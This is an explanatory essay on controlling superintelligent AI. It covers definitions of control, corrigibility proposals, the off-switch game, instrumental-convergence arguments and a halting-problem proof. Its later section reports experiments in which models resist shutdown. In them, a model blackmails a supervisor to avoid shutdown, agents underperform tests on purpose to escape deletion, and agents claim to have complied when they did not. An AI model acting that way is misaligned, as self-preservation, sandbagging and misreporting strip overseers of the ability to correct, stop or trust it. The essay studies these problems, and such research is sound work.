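# Controlling a superintelligent AI, and what investment returns are worth if control fails

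## What it means to control a system more capable than its makers

The AI control problem is how to keep an artificial intelligence correctable, stoppable and within agreed limits when it is more capable than the people who made it. In his *Written Testimony* to the United States Senate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) asked how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will eventually be more powerful than they are. Keeping it forever is the hard part, because a developer who controls this year's system has to control next year's stronger one too, and a bad enough failure leaves nobody able to try again.

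Companies build these systems for a return, and the return could be enormous. In an earlier essay, *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell supposed that general-purpose AI raised everyone on Earth to a living standard considered respectable in a rich country. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Treated as a permanent income and discounted at 5 per cent, the extra $674 trillion a year is worth about $13.5 quadrillion today. Some people argue that if control fails badly enough, no financial gain from building the system will matter, because its owners will be dead or their property claims void. The strength of that argument depends a lot on what "control" and "loss of control" mean, and writers on AI use both terms for quite different things.

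### Superintelligence and the present level of AI

A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The idea has hardly changed since the British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that would far outdo even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with today's methods, uses a stricter definition. In *The Problem* (2024), it reserves the term for systems that substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones. The difference matters little for control, because a system that can outplan its operators is no easier to control if it is worse than humans at writing poetry.

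MIRI expects AI to keep improving past the human level, partly because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and partly because of past results. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started with no knowledge of the game and was better than any human player three days later. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play against itself and learn from every result. Science and politics lack these features, so AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence of how far AI will progress in them.

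As of December 2026, AI systems are superhuman in parts of mathematics and programming. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics. As agents, programs that take actions on a computer as well as answer questions, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled engineer a day or more. Nobody has released a general superintelligence, but the leading companies have stronger models than the ones they sell, so outsiders learn what the most capable models can do after some delay.

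In mathematics and programming, as in Go, a machine can often check the answer, which is probably part of why AI got so far ahead in those fields first. Progress this uneven fits Russell's prediction that there would be no single moment at which AI exceeds human intelligence. His examples were a search engine, which has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and a chess program, which has the opposite strengths. The control problem therefore begins before superintelligence, in any field where a system surpasses the people who have to judge its work.

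### How developers correct a model

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, which its developer adjusts until the model is good at predicting the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but doesn't behave consistently. To correct this, developers have it answer the same request several times. A rater picks the best answer, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make similar answers more probable. After enough rounds, the model is helpful and mostly refuses dangerous requests, such as how to make nerve gas.

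Human raters are slow and cost money, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. It gives each answer a score r. In the standard version, the developer fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73 per cent. The developer then trains the first model on these scores, using far more of them than people could supply. Ratings can also come from programs that check whether code passes its tests, or from another AI model that grades answers against written instructions.

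The reward model learns which answers raters preferred. An answer's truth or safety affects training only as far as the rater could judge it. Someone comparing two summaries of a news article can read the article. Someone comparing two drug designs, or two programs of a hundred thousand lines each, may have little to go on except which one looks better, and training then rewards looking better. Automatic checks avoid this problem where an exact specification exists. For example, a simple proof checker can catch a false step, but no such program exists for deciding whether a business plan was honest. The standard method of correction therefore weakens just where the system has become more capable than its overseer, the person or weaker AI that judges its work.

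### Where the problem comes from

The worry about losing control of intelligent machines is about as old as the computer. In 1951, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him suggesting the same year that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but that we should feel greatly humbled as a species even so.

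Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised the problem of speed. The subtitle of his *Science* article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) warns that learning machines may develop strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers". He also saw that a machine could cause harm by obeying. *Norbert Wiener's Paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a later commentary, highlights his example of a machine that plays a war game exactly as instructed, but by rules that do not match what its country really wants. It wins on points at the cost of everything the country cares about, possibly including the country's survival.

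Five years later, Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. Gizmodo points out that most people who quote this sentence leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is strange because Good proposed to get the solution to the control problem from the machine, and a machine docile enough to answer honestly is one that people already control.

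The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "control problem" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which divided possible solutions into two groups. The first limits what a system can do, for instance by cutting it off from the internet or installing tripwires that shut it down. The second shapes what the system wants, so that it has no wish to do harm. Early usage counted both as control. *The Superintelligence Control Problem* (Conn, 2015) reprints a definition by the researcher Daniel Dewey, who described the problem as understanding and managing the risks from systems that pursue a task by plans with side effects against human interests, such as taking over physical resources that people wanted for something else. Giving a system the right values is one way to manage those risks, so it counts as control under this definition. More recent writers mostly, and rightly, treat the two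 approaches separately.

### What control consists of

The most usable definition of control over a superintelligence comes from the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. In *Control Inversion* (2025), he requires five properties for what he calls meaningful human control:

- comprehensibility: people can understand what the system is doing and why;
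- goal modification: they can change what it is working towards;
- behavioural boundaries: they can rule out certain actions, and the ruling holds;
- decision override: they can block or reverse a particular decision;
- emergency shutdown: they can stop the system altogether.

Aguirre argues that people could not in practice have all five forms of control over a superintelligence, but the list is useful whether or not he is right. It breaks the vague idea of control into parts that could be tested one at a time. It also shows how little a shutdown switch achieves alone. Shutdown is the bluntest of the five and the last resort, and an operator who does not understand what the system is doing cannot tell when to use it. The switch also has to work even if the system resists being shut down, and a system pursuing almost any goal has some reason to stay on.

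*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that most writing about loss of control never establishes what control is. It defines control more formally, as the ability to choose goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and then to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a non-empty set of such states. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, which happens whatever anyone does, or a lottery win, which no honest method produces reliably. Travel faster than light is also excluded because it is not attainable.

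One account of control separates the entity that sets a goal, such as a person or a government, from the system used to reach that goal, and sets four requirements. The entity must be able to set its goals and reset them later. The system needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It also needs enough force, speed and range of response to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. Finally, the goals of the system's parts must agree well enough with those of the whole.

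Some of these requirements match items on Aguirre's list. Comprehensibility is part of sensing, and override and shutdown are kinds of intervention. None of the five items matches requisite variety, the requirement a human overseer is most likely to fail. A person can formally hold all five of Aguirre's powers and still be unable to use them on a system that takes a thousand actions while that person reads about the first.

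The larger difference is in what people are supposed to control. Aguirre means control over an AI system. Chin and colleagues mean people's control over their own affairs, which they explicitly say need not include control over any AI. They also hold that people can lose this control without any AI gaining it. One of their examples is a court that can no longer do its job because it is swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, even though no AI has taken control of anything.

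Having one kind of control does not guarantee having the other. A laboratory might lose the ability to stop a program that runs on an isolated server and harms nobody, while humanity might still be able to switch off every AI system but no longer have any real say in where its economy is going. The broad definition counts so many ordinary failures as loss of control, which its proponents say have existed for a long time, that it cannot by itself distinguish the dangerous ones. The control problem proper concerns Aguirre's kind, power over the system. The broader kind explains why losing that power matters, and it becomes indispensable when control is lost gradually.

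### Alignment, oversight and ownership

A system is aligned if its goals match what its makers or users intend. Aguirre complains that people often confuse alignment with control. A forum post, *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”*, treats the two as separate axes, which gives four combinations. It concludes that people may have to accept one of these, a world of aligned systems over which they have no real control.

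A system could want exactly what its makers hoped it would want, and run things well, yet be impossible for anyone to switch off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that getting the goal right does not prevent this. A system whose goal is human welfare will not destroy humanity, since that would defeat the goal. But it can still reduce the chance that anyone ever uses the override, because doing so need not hurt anybody. It could make itself indispensable, or keep the committee responsible for the override contented. In the limit, people formally hold a veto that they can never exercise. The paper's only example of a system that reaches this point by pursuing its own objective is Isaac Asimov's fictional Machines, the benevolent computers that manage the world economy in a 1950 story.

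Control lets the makers of an AI system discover and correct mistakes in its goals. Losing control might do no harm if the system really is benevolent, but the makers trained it on ratings and could be wrong about that. Without control, a small error in the goal is permanent, and so is a goal that people later outgrow. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whose 2022 paper Chin and colleagues discuss, questions whether control is always good. He considers self-control usually good, but notes that control over others can amount to slavery.

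For a superintelligence, the two ideas overlap again in corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting. A corrigible superintelligence accepts constraints it could overcome. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) gives three possible explanations for this. The system may value accepting constraints, but getting it to do so is the alignment problem again. Its architecture may make escape impossible however capable it is, which nobody has demonstrated for a superintelligence. Or it may lack the ability to escape, which would mean it was less capable than assumed. The first two are Bostrom's two groups under different names. The paper also considers a fourth possibility, that a capable system would reason its way to corrigibility because human trust is useful to it, but counters with the record of Roman dictators and modern emergency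 powers, which tended to expand whenever the conditions restraining them weakened. The comparison is loose, since a dictator has human ambitions and an AI system may have none, but it does suggest that a system that defers to people because their trust is useful would stop deferring soon after that trust was no longer useful.

The opposite case is an obedient system that nobody understands. It takes any instruction and stops on request, so it has all of Aguirre's five properties except comprehensibility. Wiener's war-game machine was like this. Russell makes the same point with the genie whose master always uses the third wish to undo the first two. The third wish is a form of control, but it helps only someone who has noticed that the first two went wrong, and operators who cannot understand a system's work may not notice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a milder version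 that already occurs in organisations, where people approve decisions they cannot properly evaluate.

Oversight means watching and judging what a system does, with the power to correct it. Manheim and Homewood's *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes it from control by timing. In the paper's account, control aims to prevent failures, while oversight often detects them, repairs the damage or creates incentives to do better next time. It adds that any oversight that does prevent failures needs control to work. An auditor who reads the logs each morning can oversee a system that issues refunds, but if the same system could release a pathogen, the auditor would find out too late to prevent it.

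Even a working off switch may be unusable if shutting the system down would do too much harm. Guidance on autonomous systems from the University of York separates systems that people can turn off without undesirable consequences from those that must keep running for an extended period to remain safe. A lawnmower is the first kind and an aircraft's flight computer is the second. A system can also move from the first kind to the second without any change to its software, because people come to rely on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way of running essential services afterwards. Suppose an AI system balances the electricity grid, and the engineers who once did the job retired ten years ago. Operators could still switch the system off, but they might have nobody to take over its work. The paper's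 remedies include tight permissions and tested response procedures. It seems right to conclude, as the paper does, that control is a property of the whole arrangement of people and machines, and that putting a human somewhere in the chain does not establish it.

Ownership, by contrast, is a legal relation enforced by courts and police. A company can own the chips, the model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model) and the right to the profits without having any of the five properties. A thief who copies the weights controls a system without owning it. In ordinary life, the gap between ownership and control does little harm. A runaway horse still belongs to its owner because the horse cannot stop a court from enforcing the owner's claim. Aguirre doubts that this would hold for a superintelligence. He thinks its first developer "would not control or possess it for long if at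 all", and would only have determined who brought it into the world.

Control always belongs to a particular person or group. Chin and colleagues stress that, in the same situation, one group can be in control while another has lost it. A company with a perfectly obedient superintelligence would have solved the control problem for itself, but everybody else might have no say in what the system does.

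### Degrees of losing control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or stop a system, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. It is a matter of degree. Charlotte Stix and colleagues, in 2025 work that Chin and colleagues summarise, grade it by severity (how much harm follows) and persistence (how long it lasts before people regain control, if they do).

Contained incidents rank low on both damage and persistence. Air Canada's chatbot promised customers discounts that the company's policy did not allow, and AI agents working on the code of Amazon's cloud service inadvertently shut parts of it down, which disrupted communications around the world. Chin and colleagues list both among their cases. The second did much more damage than the first, but in neither case did the system obstruct people trying to fix the problem. A system that copied itself to servers its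 developer could not reach would be different, even if it did no damage at first, because a mishap becomes a loss of control in the strict sense when it persists.

People can also lose control of AI without any incident. Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues named this gradual disempowerment in 2025. They argue that steady, incremental improvement in AI is enough to cause it, even if no system seeks power. In a passage quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commentary on their paper, they observe that most scenarios instead involve AI systems outmanoeuvring people after a sudden jump in capability or a coordinated betrayal.

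In their account, people lose control of the institutions they depend on. People steer an economy or a state partly by explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because it cannot run without them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a firm needs staff, so both have a reason to look after people. That reason weakens as AI takes over the work. Losing influence in one domain then leads to losses in others, since whoever has economic power can shape culture and politics, which in turn shape the economy. Competition adds to the loss of control. Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, mention the possibility that companies and governments hand over control bit by bit to stay efficient and competitive. Russell adds a psychological explanation, in which people let machines manage civilisation because exertion is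 tiring, and grow steadily feebler. He credits the idea to E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*.

Under Aguirre's definition, it is hard to say when control was lost in this scenario, because each system might have passed all five tests on the day it went into service. The loss is clear under the broader definition, since people can no longer set goals for their society and reach them. Nobody can say with much confidence how likely this is. The argument rests on reasoning about incentives, no economy has stopped needing people before, and the early stages would look just like ordinary automation. Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People may get richer while their share of influence falls, and some of them would be the shareholders.

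Takeover is the sudden counterpart, in which AI systems acquire decisive power against human wishes. Ngo and colleagues expect any gain in power by misaligned systems to come at humanity's expense, partly because many kinds of power, including military power, are zero-sum. The philosopher Adam Bales, in a 2024 account that Chin and colleagues also summarise, describes three forms of disempowerment that might follow. AI systems might actively rule over people, undermine people's power to get what they want, or merely play the key role in deciding humanity's future. People could survive any of these, and an owner might still hold a share certificate that no court could enforce.

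Extinction goes further than other losses of control, which leave people who might, with luck, regain some of it. It need not involve hostility; according to Dewey, a system could cause it through neglect, by taking resources that people need to live and using them for its task. MIRI expects extinction if superintelligence is built with anything like present methods, while Ngo and colleagues write more cautiously of an existential threat. Takeover and gradual disempowerment could each lead to extinction too.

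## Why such a system might resist correction or shutdown

### Instrumental goals

A system that pursues a goal usually has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A coffee robot doesn't need a survival instinct to protect its power supply. Staying on is an instrumental goal, which means it is worth pursuing because it helps achieve another goal.

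Some intermediate goals are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The usual examples are staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, improving oneself and acquiring resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the general argument in 2008, and Bostrom put it in its standard form in 2012.

The most direct reason such a system might resist correction is that it would try to keep its present goals. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that maximises some quantity U and then learns that its programmers meant it to maximise something else. The agent judges every option by U, including the option of letting the programmers change it. Because the change would lead to less U, the agent has a reason to resist it or to hide the mistake, even if it understands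 what the programmers meant.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument. It models an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a numerical reward. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can settle in any of four states, one of them shutdown, with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign those rewards, and shutdown gets the 4 in six of them. In the other 18, the best policy avoids shutdown. With a hundred such states, shutdown is best in one assignment in a hundred. The theorems extend this kind of counting to much more complicated environments, such as the game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leaves the player with one reachable outcome instead of thousands.

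"Most goals", in these theorems, therefore means most ways of shuffling rewards among states. AI designers don't choose rewards this way, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their proofs also assume an agent that behaves optimally in an environment it can fully observe. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that the result would support fears of catastrophe if agents thought they had to disempower humanity completely to prevent their own shutdown, which is a much stronger claim than that they would prefer to stay on.

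Philosophers have challenged other steps in the argument. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's basic desires are random and works out which choices are then more likely to be rational. Gallow finds a bias towards keeping one's desires, as Bostrom expected, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. But a bias only makes a choice more likely than it would otherwise be, which falls far short of Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two leading accounts supports his argument.

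In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. They reason that an agent that drops a goal has not failed to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. They may be right about rationality, but a program that scores possible futures by its present goal will still give a low score to futures in which somebody has changed that goal.

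*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes a better objection. A system may have many goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes, so staying on might serve some of its goals and damage others. A catastrophe would also damage many of them. So even if systems generally tend to stay on, it does not follow that one would do so while its operators were urgently telling it to stop before it killed everyone.

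The dispute is then about what a system learns in training. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to settle it in 2023 by assuming that a system is equally likely to learn any reward function that produces the best behaviour in training. Turner's counting argument then applies again in unfamiliar situations, and the system will usually avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that learning doesn't work like this. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even though it has never encountered one. He is right that trained models generalise, but they may generalise from the wrong lesson, such as that they should please whoever is grading them. Neither the theorems nor Thorstad's example shows how often that happens.

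### The off-switch game

A system might have reason to leave its off switch alone if it treated a person's use of the switch as information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled this idea as a simple game. A robot is considering an action but is unsure what the action is worth to the human it works for. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or propose the action and wait, so that the human can stop it. The robot's payoff equals the human's.

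If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, since the human will stop bad actions and allow good ones. If the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad, waiting is strictly better. An ordinary agent, which treats its goal as certain, has no such reason to wait and leaves the switch alone only if the human is perfectly rational.

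Real people make mistakes, which can make deferring to them the worse choice for the robot. In a simplified version of the game, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and the human makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Acting at once is worth 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10. If the robot defers, it gains 10 when the action is good and the human allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and the human misses it. Deferring is therefore worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, which simplifies to 10p − 10e. When p is above one half, deferring is better only if e is below 1 − p.

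| Robot's confidence (p) | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time | Highest human error rate at which the robot defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 0.90 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |

The robot's own chance of being wrong is 1 − p, so it defers to people only when they are less likely to be wrong than it is. With a superintelligence, that would rarely be the case, more or less by definition, and its reason to keep the off switch would fade as it became more capable than its overseer.

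If the machine's confidence is justified, people do better on average when it ignores their mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. But p is only the machine's own estimate. A system with a badly specified goal may be 99 per cent sure and wrong, and it will bypass the switch just as readily as one that is 99 per cent sure and right. An overseer who knows less than either system can't easily tell which one he has.

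The result also depends on the stakes being equal. Suppose a bad action does 1,000 units of harm instead of 10. At p = 0.99, acting at once then has a slightly negative expected value, and the robot will defer to a human who errs almost half the time. A machine that gave catastrophe this much weight would therefore accept a lot of human error, provided it recognised that a catastrophe was possible.

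Other assumptions are harder to relax. One is that the human is the robot's only source of information about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what people want, and then decide for itself. Another is that the robot is trying to serve the human. Soares and colleagues argue that uncertainty doesn't help if the mistake lies in how the system works out what people want. Their example is a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it will investigate, but it will still resist anyone who tries to stop it drugging people.

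Later work has extended the theory but has not removed this difficulty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of belief and human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the players private information, which is closer to the position of a machine that knows more than its overseer. Giving the overseer more information can make the machine defer either more or less, so explaining everything to the overseer does not guarantee that the machine will defer more.

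### Attempts to build in corrigibility

As Soares and colleagues define it, a corrigible system accepts correction and shutdown and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It also repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them. It keeps itself correctable as it changes and ensures that any new systems it builds are correctable too.

Soares and colleagues reject the obvious approach of adding penalties for deception and for tampering with the shutdown switch, because the system would still have a reason to search for forms of manipulation that the penalties did not cover. They would rather design the system so that it has no such reason.

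The 2015 paper "Corrigibility" examines whether an agent could be designed to accept shutdown. Its agent has two utility functions, one for its normal work and one that rewards shutting down after somebody presses a button. If the reward for shutting down is too small, the agent has a reason to prevent the button press, and if it is too large, the agent has a reason to cause the press, perhaps by frightening its operators.

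Utility indifference aims to make an AI neither resist shutdown nor seek it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. A clever AI would deal with the guard first, unless it did not care whether the explosives went off. To make an agent indifferent in this way, Soares and colleagues add a correction to the shutdown reward so that the agent expects the same total utility whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent then shuts down when told to, and it will not give up even a little utility to change the chance of a press.

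Unfortunately, the agent won't make even a small effort to keep the button working either. If it writes software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it won't do any extra work to make the machinery obey a shutdown command. The agent also behaves as though nobody will ever press the button, which would lead it to arrange its own shutdown after every bad outcome. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Because it counts only the cases in which the button stays unpressed, and those are now all heads, it values building the arm at 10.

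The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 why it is hard to design an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone. His first theorem, which Thorstad sets out in detail, considers an agent that can prevent a button press, cause one, or do neither. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably prevent the press. If it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed, it will cause the press. Most of the theorem's assumptions are standard requirements of rational choice, such as having transitive preferences and preferring a higher chance of a better outcome. The most important assumption is that the agent cares only about results and has no objection to tampering as such.

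Thorstad argues that this assumption fails once a person has asked the agent to stop. His dog would rather eat something it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be bad, and an agent that respects people's wishes will not regard obeying and disobeying as equally good. This is a fair point about the theorem, but it doesn't help developers who are unsure whether training has produced that respect, and they are the ones who most need a working shutdown switch.

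Thornley's own proposal is to drop the requirement that the agent have a preference between every pair of outcomes. His agent has preferences between two courses of events only if they last equally long. It has no preference between a short run and a long one, which is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever pays £100 more, but someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in law will usually still be unable to rank them if one pays £100 more. An agent that cannot rank long runs against short ones has no reason to give anything up for a longer run, and small changes in what each run offers don't give it one.

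Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this in 2026 on small agents they trained to collect coins in a grid, where stepping on a button postponed the end of the game. The training reduced an agent's reward when it repeatedly chose the same game length. According to Thorstad, the agents spread their choices almost as evenly as possible over the available lengths and collected nearly as many coins as they could within the length they chose.

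This neutrality can greatly reduce an agent's reward. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 100, a neutral agent picks each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent would get 100. The test also leaves out the most important situation, because a perfectly neutral agent postpones the end in half of its games but nobody in the grid ever asks it to stop.

Researchers have proposed several rival designs, but none has been proven on a system close to superintelligence. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) scores an agent's actions by the reward it would expect if it could block changes to its goals without giving anything up, so that actually blocking them gains it nothing. The method worked in grid worlds and, as a written instruction, with language models. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) would make shutdown the system's final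 goal, so that a system that escaped control would turn itself off. One objection is that such a system might threaten people to make them shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves exact corrigibility for a single round of the off-switch game with private information. It also proves a limit on the probability of failure over longer periods, if the system has learned its safety values accurately enough. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) would combine the two main ideas, the robot's uncertainty and Thornley's gaps in preference.

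### Do current models resist shutdown?

In experiments in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 access to fictional emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. It blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1 per cent of the samples in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was in a test.

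Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether thirteen models would resist being shut down. The models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, a notice warned them that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

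Google DeepMind's interpretability team reran the experiment and argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models resisted shutdown only because they were trying to finish their work. The team read the reasoning of the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found a misguided attempt to complete what the model took to be its main task. The models stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. Thorstad reports that they also stopped when the team told them they would be wiped and replaced by something more capable, which one would not expect of a system trying to survive.

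Task completion is the better explanation of Palisade's results. The coffee robot resists shutdown for the same reason, so the results support a narrow form of the instrumental argument, in which a system protects itself to finish its current task. They do not support the broader fear that training creates a general drive to survive. In these tests, a clear instruction was also enough to outweigh the system's task-based reason for protecting itself.

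Two larger studies appeared in late 2026. One of them, *ShutdownMod*, by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley (2026), inserted stop requests into recordings of agents doing programming and other computer tasks. It ran 63,000 tests on seven models and gave each model a way to check that a request really came from its operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, had the highest rate, at 11.7 per cent.

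When the agents could not check whether a stop request was genuine, Qwen's rate of disobedience on the same tasks rose to 47.5 per cent, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23 per cent. Some of this is sensible caution, because an agent that stops for anybody is easy to sabotage. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files the agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen none. A raw rate of disobedience can therefore make a careful system look dangerous. But suspicion does not explain every case, since some agents confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, often saying that they had work to finish.

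Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more resistance in *SurvAIval* because they deliberately looked for it. In each of their 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about its own future, such as whether to accept deletion or give up access to a system. Most scenarios also put the agent under heavy pressure. The researchers count anything that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining as self-preservation, whatever the reason for it. By this broad definition, 15 models showed self-preservation in 26.4 per cent of 6,944 episodes. In 70 per cent of those episodes, the agent's employer never got the outcome it needed.

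Their matched scenarios bear on the dispute about motives because they keep the decision the same and change who is harmed by it. Agents taking a short knowledge test deliberately gave wrong answers in 24 per cent of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 per cent when the score had no such consequence. They had no unfinished task that could explain the difference. But when the researchers asked a coding agent to delete itself and its memory, it resisted in 10 per cent of episodes, and in 54 per cent if the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents were, if anything, more protective of an ordinary software tool than of themselves, at 64 per cent against 51. Self-preservation and concern for the task both seem to motivate resistance, and they respond to different remedies. Threatening an agent with restriction instead of deletion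 cut the cases in which it cited its own fate from 10 to 3 per cent of all episodes, but did not change how often it cited the task.

More capable models do not always resist more. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate, 64 per cent, and its newer Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, 4 per cent. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61 per cent, while the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 was among the lowest. Developers can apparently train away much of this behaviour, or at least the part they can see. In 35 per cent of the self-preservation episodes, the agent promised to take the step that would end or limit it but never did, and in another 9 per cent it claimed to have taken a step that it had not taken. Anyone who read only the conversation would have thought the agent had complied.

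## Arguments that a superintelligence cannot be controlled, and the replies

Developers can train away much of the resistance they see in present models, but some writers argue that nobody will ever manage this with a superintelligence. They don't all mean the same thing. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, distinguishing two uses of the word "impossible". One refers to a mathematical proof from stated axioms. The other means "I can't see any way to do that", which describes an unsolved problem. A third claim is that control may be achievable, but people will probably build a superintelligence before they achieve it. If control is impossible, nobody should ever build such a system. If it is only unsolved, research could solve it, and if it is unlikely to be solved in time, slowing down would help.

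### The halting-problem proof

The nearest thing to a mathematical proof comes from Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which appeared in a journal in 2021. They call a machine containable if some procedure would stop it from acting whenever its program was going to harm people, and would otherwise let it act. Their proof rests on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input. The argument then runs as follows:

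1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker. It takes any program and input, always finishes, and always says correctly whether running that program will harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot harm anyone itself.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out an action that harms people.
4. The new program harms people if T halts on I, and only then.
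5. Give the new program to the harm checker. Its answer reveals whether T halts on I.
6. T and I could be anything, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Nobody can solve the halting problem, so the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program a general-purpose computer can run, and that it could take at least one harmful action. Perfect containment would need the perfect checker, so it is also impossible. They add that, by a related result called Rice's theorem, no general test can determine whether a program is superintelligent.

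The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is valid, but it applies equally to a laptop. They accept that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, and that people are still sensible to use their phones. They doubt that people could be as confident in practice about a superintelligence, but concede that computability theory can't settle this.

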